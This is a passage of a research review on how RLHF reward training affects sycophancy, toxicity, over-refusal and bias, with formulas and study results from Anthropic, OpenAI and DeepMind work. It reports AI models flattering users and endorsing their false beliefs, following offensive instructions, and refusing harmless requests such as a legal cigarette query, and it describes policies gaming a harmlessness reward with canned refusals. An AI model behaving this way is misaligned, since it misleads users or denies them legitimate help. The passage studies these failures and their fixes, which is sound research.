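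The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score a persuasive response that agreed with the user and one that corrected them. The agreeing response scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

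These percentages are close to a worst case. Each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model, while the corrections were written by people and gave no explanation, so the 95% may partly reflect the agreeing responses' greater detail and polish. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so they probably chose false responses because they found them convincing, not because they felt flattered.

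Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes about poems more often as it underwent reinforcement learning against this reward model. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, the chosen responses repeated those mistakes less often and agreed less often with users' wrong answers. A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement can therefore still reduce sycophancy overall.

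### How strongly raters favour agreement

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three sets of human preference data. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how much each response agreed with it. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of the human majority about 92% of the time.

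| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Chosen response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, the two responses agreed equally. Part of the difference is harmless, since raters also favoured agreement with users whose factual claims were valid. The datasets diverged most when users were wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study diverse values.

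So raters don't generally prefer to see users' mistakes confirmed, but some groups do on some subjects. Even a dataset with little of this bias could lead a reward model to favor agreement with errors. If most users in the dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

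### When reward training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a preference for agreement in the reward makes the policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false view, and count each response as either agreeing or correcting. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. Their covariance formula, applied to the closed-form policy from the first section, then gives the change in the rate of agreement:

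$$p_{\text{after}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0),\qquad Z=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$, which is the same as a positive correlation between agreement and $e^{\beta r}$.

Under weak optimisation pressure the condition is simpler. For small β, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the change is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

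where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement then increases if it earns more reward on average than correction.

The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model that is sure of its knowledge changes little. It is 0.16 for a model that agrees with the mistaken user 20% of the time, but only about 0.01 for one that does so 1% of the time. Suppose every agreeing response about muscle and fat scores 1 and every correction scores 0. Reward training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta}$:

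| Agreement before reward training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

Because of its knowledge, the second model still corrects the user more than nine times out of ten at moderate pressure, but at β = 5 it agrees with the user most of the time.

Average rewards can be misleading under stronger pressure because $e^{\beta r}$ gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose a tenth of the corrections explain the error so well that they score 3, while the rest still score 0. Corrections now average 0.3, well below the 1 point for agreement. In the model that started at 20%, agreement rises to 23% at β = 0.5 but falls to 4% at β = 2, because the excellent corrections become much more likely. A few agreeing responses with very high scores would have the opposite effect. A small trial at low pressure may therefore wrongly predict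 whether agreement will rise or fall at higher pressure. This sensitivity to the highest scores may also help explain why reinforcement learning and best-of-N affected sycophancy differently in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

### How rater bias produces the reward gap

A reward model learns how to score agreement against correction from pairs that contain one response of each kind. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias on these pairs as the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing response $y_1$ over the correcting response $y_0$:

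$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two rewards. So if raters' choices fit that model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the average reward gap $\bar r_1-\bar r_0$. Raters who choose agreement 60% of the time in every pair produce a gap of 0.41 points. To produce the one-point gap in the muscle example, they would have to choose it 73% of the time.

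The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose 90% of the agreeing responses over a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% defend the user's error so absurdly that raters choose them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the absurd responses lose so heavily. Weak reward training would therefore make agreement slightly less common.

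This exception holds only under weak pressure. In the same example, agreement increases once β exceeds about 0.1, because the policy can drop the absurd responses and keep the popular ones. At β = 1, a model's rate of agreement would rise from 20% to 25%.

Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and a poor fit can reverse the sign of the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is at least $B-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between agreement and correction, and all probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if $B$ exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 56% of the time.

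Raters could have this bias because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses. The large difference in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge responses to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but that dataset differs from the others in too many ways for the result to be conclusive.

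### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken view or an unfounded objection. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct them, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

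On most prompts, the reward was higher for truthful responses. The researchers acknowledge that some of the positive gaps may also come from style, because the instruction to support the user could have made responses more encouraging or less hedged. A few questions had no factual answer, such as one about the model's favourite colour.

The researchers then applied more optimization pressure to a different language model, using best-of-N selection. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had earned more reward than correction, and fell on prompts where correction had earned more. The test was not very demanding, since the same reward model had measured the gaps and picked the winning responses. It mainly shows that gaps measured on one model's responses carry over to another's. A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the version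 before PPO, but this comparison is less controlled because the PPO model was an existing public one and may have been trained with a different reward.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from each response that agrees with a mistaken user:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

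In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the extra point for agreement and keeps the first model at 20%. The penalty does not change the reward's other preferences, such as for clear or polite responses. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree with the mistaken user no more often than the reference model does. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy that the reference model already had.

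The researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts in which the user is mistaken, because a separate penalty for each prompt would require too much computation and might not generalize to new prompts. The single penalty keeps sycophancy steady on average, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it decreases on others.

Detecting agreement is the harder problem. Developers must know which users are mistaken, or the penalty will teach the model to contradict people who are right. They also need a detector that recognises every form of agreement, including selective emphasis and a failure to object. Suppose the detector in the muscle example misses a fifth of the agreeing responses, and these missed responses make up 4% of the reference model's output. At β = 2, training raises their share to 24%, and total agreement rises from 20% to 36%. That is still much lower than the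 65% without a penalty, but the detector misses two-thirds of the remaining sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Sycophancy before reward training

The theory explains how reward training changes a model's rate of agreement, but not why the reference model already agrees with mistaken users. Yao and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found two behaviours that seem to begin at different stages.

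In one test, researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question that the model could answer correctly, where B was wrong. They measured the model's original lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and how much of it the suggestion removed. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion removes the whole lead.

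Suggestions moved every base model towards the wrong answer, and a professor's opinion moved it further than the opinion of a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept the ranking of suggestions by how strongly they affected the model. It also made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives two to twenty times as large, so the trained models changed their answers less often even where suggestions moved them just as far. The overconfidence described in earlier sections can therefore look like resistance to sycophancy, but it also makes a model harder to correct when the user is right.

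The base models' deference may be partly a response to the mere mention of an option. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

In the other test, the model answered first and the user then objected without giving a reason. The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They gave way even more often when the user named a wrong alternative, switching to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. Most of these models were only slightly less likely to switch when they had held their original answer firmly.

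This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers and no reward. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave in most often and DPO reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce it, as Shapira and colleagues' theory allows. The supervised stage also affects how much the tendency can change, because $p(1-p)$ is largest for a model that gives in half the time.

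These results come from small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. They may not apply to current agents that reason before they answer, or to conversations longer than two turns.

### An attempt to link sycophancy to calibration

If reward training teaches a model to endorse false answers, it might also make the model's confidence less accurate. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and gained 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured its calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

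The expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. Random variation would produce a difference that large about 38% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the training harmed calibration, let alone caused the collapse that the paper's title refers to. The comparison with a model that had received ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers was also inconclusive (p = 0.41). After Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities, the sycophantic model's error fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the ordinarily fine-tuned model and 0.060 for the original model.

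The result doesn't rule out a link either. Qwen3-8B was somewhat resistant to the training. It corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began, and Sahoo suggests that longer training or a stronger reward would have had more effect. The test questions also didn't include a user's opinion. A model could learn to agree with mistaken users and remain just as well calibrated when nobody has suggested an answer. A better test would measure calibration on the same questions with and without a user suggesting a wrong answer.

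### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour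 agreeable responses.

The new model did well on the standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The release process also had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a problem that the reward had caused.

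OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, and consider an additional trial phase with volunteers.

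This account supports the theory that training on approval can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for versions of the update without the user ratings. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Later research suggests that giving a model memory of its user can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user before it. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures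 measure how sensitive the models are, not how often the problem occurs in practice. But they show that a model can become more sycophantic without any change to its reward or weights.

### Warmth as a training goal

Developers may also encourage agreement when they only want to make a model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks, and the increase was greatest when users expressed vulnerability. In their summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

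The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for making responses warmer. These called for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal style, but required every factual detail to stay the same, so the training material was not meant to teach errors. The models may have extended validation from feelings to beliefs. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

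A similar confusion can affect the reward when a language model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model with instructions favouring the value and another with instructions favouring its opposite.

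For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value was more sycophantic than the other model in its pair. On average, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. Supportiveness produced the largest difference, at 6 points. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement, whereas 20 values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. Much therefore depends on how the instructions define a value. For example, a developer can reward a model for comforting a worried user without rewarding it for confirming the user's mistaken beliefs.

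## Helpfulness against toxicity, harmful compliance and social bias

RLHF can make a dialogue agent more or less willing to do harm, depending on what the reward measures. Suppose a user asks for a letter that threatens a neighbour, and the reference model writes it half the time and refuses otherwise. At β = 2, the policy writes the letter 88% of the time if raters judge only helpfulness and score it one point above the refusal, but 12% of the time if they judge only harmlessness and score it one point below. But people also ask for firm letters that threaten nobody, and if the reward model doesn't distinguish those requests from the harmful one, the policy will learn to refuse them too.

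### InstructGPT followed toxic instructions better

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when training InstructGPT, even if a request was potentially harmful. They asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 5,000 text openings, many of them already offensive, and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

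| Instruction | GPT-3 (base model) | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was 16% less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and 40% more toxic when told to be offensive. With no instruction, the two were about equally toxic. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 of the openings, both with the respectful instruction and with no instruction, and found the same pattern in those two conditions.

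The middle column helps separate the effects of the two training stages. Supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of the improvement under the respectful instruction, so reward training added little. The rise under the offensive instruction appeared only after reward training, which taught the model to follow instructions more reliably, including offensive ones.

The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, responded least to the offensive instruction. It scored 0.263 for toxicity, close to the 0.250 of a GPT-3 model the same size. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, against 0.261 for its GPT-3 counterpart. The largest InstructGPT was less toxic than the middle one, so the effect did not simply grow with size, but a model does need some ability to follow instructions in order to follow harmful ones.

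InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in the person described, such as whether "Carl" or "Jerome" is an especially hard worker, and measured bias by how unevenly each model split its probability between them. With no instruction, the two models did about equally well. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT split its probability more unevenly. The measure ignores which sentence the model prefers, so a model that strongly favours the sentence contradicting the stereotype also counts as biased. Reward training generally sharpens a model's probabilities, which may partly explain the result.

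### Anthropic's conflicting comparisons

Anthropic's first assistant was also trained with a reward for harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one task, crowdworkers asked for help with things like writing or planning and picked the better of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into helping with a crime or using toxic language and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the rejected one.

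A reward model trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance (50%) on the other set, which means it had learned a preference that was systematically wrong for the other task. This is probably because the helpfulness data favour the response that engages more with the request, and in the harmlessness data that response is often the harmful one.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could learn to judge both, and large models learned this more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

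The effect of training on other abilities also depended on model size. After RLHF for both goals, small models did worse on standard language benchmarks than before, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better without worked examples in the prompt and about as well with them.

Training could still favour harmlessness over helpfulness. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that these policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score by recognising a sensitive request and writing "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being useful.

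The data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so each conversation continued from the bad reply, and the data contained few examples of good replies to persistent attackers. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and proposed that raters pick the best response in future.

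Even so, adding the harmlessness data made models far harder to provoke into harmful replies than models trained only for helpfulness, and they were still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes the combined model as significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one. This comparison is some of the clearest early evidence that RLHF can reduce harmful and toxic output, because both kinds of model were trained the same way and differed mainly in what their raters had judged.

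### What happens inside a reward model with two goals

Four years later, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used Anthropic's data to look more closely at the conflict. They trained helpful reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, harmless ones on the harmlessness comparisons and mixed ones on both. They trained each type three times from each of six small language models, making 54 reward models in total. They then tested whether each reward model gave the better of two responses a higher score. Random scores would be right 50% of the time on the tests shown here.

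| What the reward model should prefer | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refusing an unsafe request (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answering a safe request that looks unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| The better answer to an ordinary request (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
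| A plain correct answer over an attractive one that misses the point (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The helpful reward models almost always scored compliance above refusal, while the harmless ones did the reverse almost as a rule. The harmless ones also did better on several tests in which the worse answer looks more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. A simpler explanation is that these models score answers lower when they look helpful. That would make them right when such answers are bad, and would also explain why they were right only 16% of the time on the ordinary requests.

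The mixed models usually did worse than the better of the two specialists on each test, and Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other. The loss was much larger for harmlessness. Across the eight harmlessness tests, the mixed models averaged 61%, compared with 71% for the harmless models. Across all 17 helpfulness tests, they averaged about 50%, almost the same as the helpful models' 51%. Anthropic's data contain more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones, which may partly explain why harmlessness fell more.

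The mixed models were also the only ones that distinguished requests to refuse from requests to answer. With the two XSTest results weighted equally, accuracy was 51% for the helpful models, 52% for the harmless models and 75% for the mixed models. A harmless model's near-perfect score on unsafe requests is a poor target, because a reward model can reach it by preferring every refusal.

To find the source of the interference, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons in each model that were most active on its own training goal. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpful and harmless models, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and by 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons identified in only one of the two models lowered accuracy by about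 one point or less.

They then copied activity from the specialists into the mixed model's shared neurons. On harmlessness tests, activity from the helpful model and activity from the harmless model tended to shift accuracy in opposite directions, whereas with randomly chosen neurons, both usually shifted it in the same direction. The effect was close to zero on helpfulness tests. The mixed models therefore seem to fall short partly because the two goals require incompatible activity in the same neurons.

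These reward models all came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are very small by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled mixed data better, perhaps because they have more capacity to represent the two goals separately. The interference may therefore be much weaker in the reward models developers use now.

### Sparrow's separate rewards

DeepMind's Sparrow is the most complete early attempt to avoid combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model. Glaese and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Some of Sparrow's 23 rules were about harm, such as a ban on stereotypes, and others were about accuracy or usefulness, such as not claiming to have a body and staying on topic.

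Sparrow's training used two kinds of reward model. One predicted which response raters would prefer. The other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a dialogue. The data for this second model came from conversations in which raters received one rule, tried to make the agent break it, and reported whether they had succeeded.

Asking raters about specific rules gave better data than asking about harm in general. When raters judged the same conversations for harm, their agreement was 0.53 with specific rules and 0.37 with one general rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on the specific rules was also better at detecting conversations in which the agent broke any of them than one trained on the general rule, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77. The general rule still helped find gaps, since at least 19 of 566 conversations that tested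 it revealed a harm that no specific rule covered.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers added the two rewards together. Preference scores and rule scores have different ranges, so they first put them on a common scale. If $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score and $\bar r_{\text{rule}}$ is the average score over all the rules, the main part of the reward was

$$R=\frac{r_{\text{pref}}-\mu_{\text{pref}}}{s_{\text{pref}}}+\frac{\bar r_{\text{rule}}-\mu_{\text{rule}}}{s_{\text{rule}}},$$

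where each $\mu$ is a running mean and each $s$ a running standard deviation. Smaller terms rewarded responses that were short and correctly formatted. With this scaling, a response that is one standard deviation better than usual on preference gains as much as one that is equally far above average on the rules. Without it, whichever score varied more would dominate.

When preference and rule scores are added together, a high preference score can offset a broken rule. Averaging the rule scores also reduces the weight of each rule. A response that is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the 23rd still has an average rule score of 0.96.

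Sparrow used a stricter formula to choose among finished responses. It generated eight candidates and scored each one by multiplying the geometric mean of its probabilities of following each rule by a preference score between 0 and 1. For the same response, the geometric mean over 23 rules is 0.82. It would be zero if the response were certain to break a rule.

Glaese and colleagues measured how often raters preferred each version of the agent to two prompted versions of Chinchilla, and how often each version broke a rule when people tried to make it do so. Reinforcement learning followed by a choice among eight responses gave the best result on both measures, with a violation rate of 8%, so choosing the best of the tested models required no trade-off between them.

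In a separate comparison, training on the preference reward alone made responses much more popular with raters but also raised the rate of rule violations above the prompted model's. Adding the rule reward lowered violations, and so did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts. Doing both gave the fewest violations, and raters still clearly preferred the agent to the prompted model.

The overall figure of 8% averages over large differences between rules. Training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attempts to elicit stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect their raters' well-being. Sparrow also often found web pages that supported a medical claim or a stereotype. Many of the people who chose preferred responses had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded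 violations.

### Bias that no single answer reveals

Sparrow also became more biased on two of the tests that Glaese and colleagues ran. On BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, the bias score for questions without enough information to answer rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, and rose more for physical appearance, disability and age. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender when deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

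On BBQ, much of the increase came from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. For example, an agent that names someone on 20% of the ambiguous questions, and follows the stereotype in 62.5% of those answers, has a bias score of 0.2 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.05. If it starts to name someone on 40% of the questions, its score doubles to 0.10, even though it still follows the stereotype in 62.5% of those answers.

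Raters' dislike of unhelpful answers probably contributed to this. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked responses down most for refusing a reasonable request, and Sparrow's rules required it to answer the user's question. If an agent learns in training that answering usually gets a higher reward than saying "I don't know", it may also answer questions where "I don't know" is correct.

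The rule against stereotypes did not prevent this because Glaese and colleagues applied it to one conversation at a time. A rater can recognise a sentence such as "women don't make good scientists" as a violation. But if the agent nearly always named a man when users asked for a notable scientist, each answer would follow the rule, and the bias would be visible only to someone who counted the answers.

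The ordinary RLHF objective has the same limit. It scores each response and then averages the scores, so it can't reward a balanced mix of answers, but it can easily make the mix less balanced. If the reference model names a man 70% of the time, and those answers earn one extra point because the names are more familiar to raters, the policy will name a man about 95% of the time at β = 2, even if no rater prefers men.

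Training can also strengthen a bias that the base model already had. Bai and colleagues found that the gender biases of their large RLHF models closely followed those of the original language models, and looked much like the originals' biases at a lower temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. After RLHF, their models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers could not easily tell whether the differences between groups had changed. Glaese and colleagues also found a bias that was already in the base model. On the harder sentences in Winobias, another pronoun test, Chinchilla and Sparrow were both about 36 points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype.

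Glaese and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that reducing toxicity can make these problems worse. For example, a model that lowers its toxicity score by avoiding any mention of a minority group becomes less useful to members of that group.

### Rewarding answers as well as refusals

In 2023, OpenAI addressed excessive caution when it trained GPT-4. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it should not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products", although cigarettes are legal. OpenAI had GPT-4 itself classify responses using a written rubric with categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. During RLHF, the policy earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. The later version warned about smoking and then suggested tobacco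 shops and duty-free sales.

GPT-4 produced toxic text for 0.73% of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It was also 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. OpenAI credits its safety training, but GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

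Still, these results, together with Anthropic's comparison and Sparrow's rule reward, support the conclusion that RLHF has reduced toxic and harmful output when raters or rules penalised it. InstructGPT's reward prioritised following instructions, and the model's toxicity rose or fell depending on what the instructions asked for.

### Safe completions

An agent rewarded for both refusals and answers still has to choose between refusing outright and answering in full, and for some requests neither is appropriate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance, the model answered in full. When the researchers asked for the same details in more suspicious wording, it refused outright. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent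 intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

Yuan and colleagues proposed to judge the response instead, and OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. The model first trains on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational detail when some of the content is risky, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each response then receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

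$$r=h\,s.$$

Some invented scores for a dangerous request show how this differs from adding the two:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Instructions with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the reward is the sum of helpfulness and safety, full instructions score almost as high as a bare refusal. If it is the product, they score zero, however helpful they are. A bare refusal also scores low, so the reward favors responses that are both useful and safe. This is close to the "hostage negotiation" that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022, because a response can get a high $h$ by serving the user's underlying needs even when it doesn't do what they asked.

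The product is only as reliable as the safety score. If the reward model mistakenly gave the full instructions a safety score of 0.2, their reward would be twice that of the bare refusal.

OpenAI also changed its policy on what counts as unsafe. The model was previously told to refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing, but a response now counts as unsafe if it would make harm materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure, and it should still refuse if the user says they intend to hurt someone.

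To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and, if so, graded its helpfulness.

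In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. However, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is less than it sounds, because a bare refusal scored 1 and a refusal with safety advice scored 2. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways.

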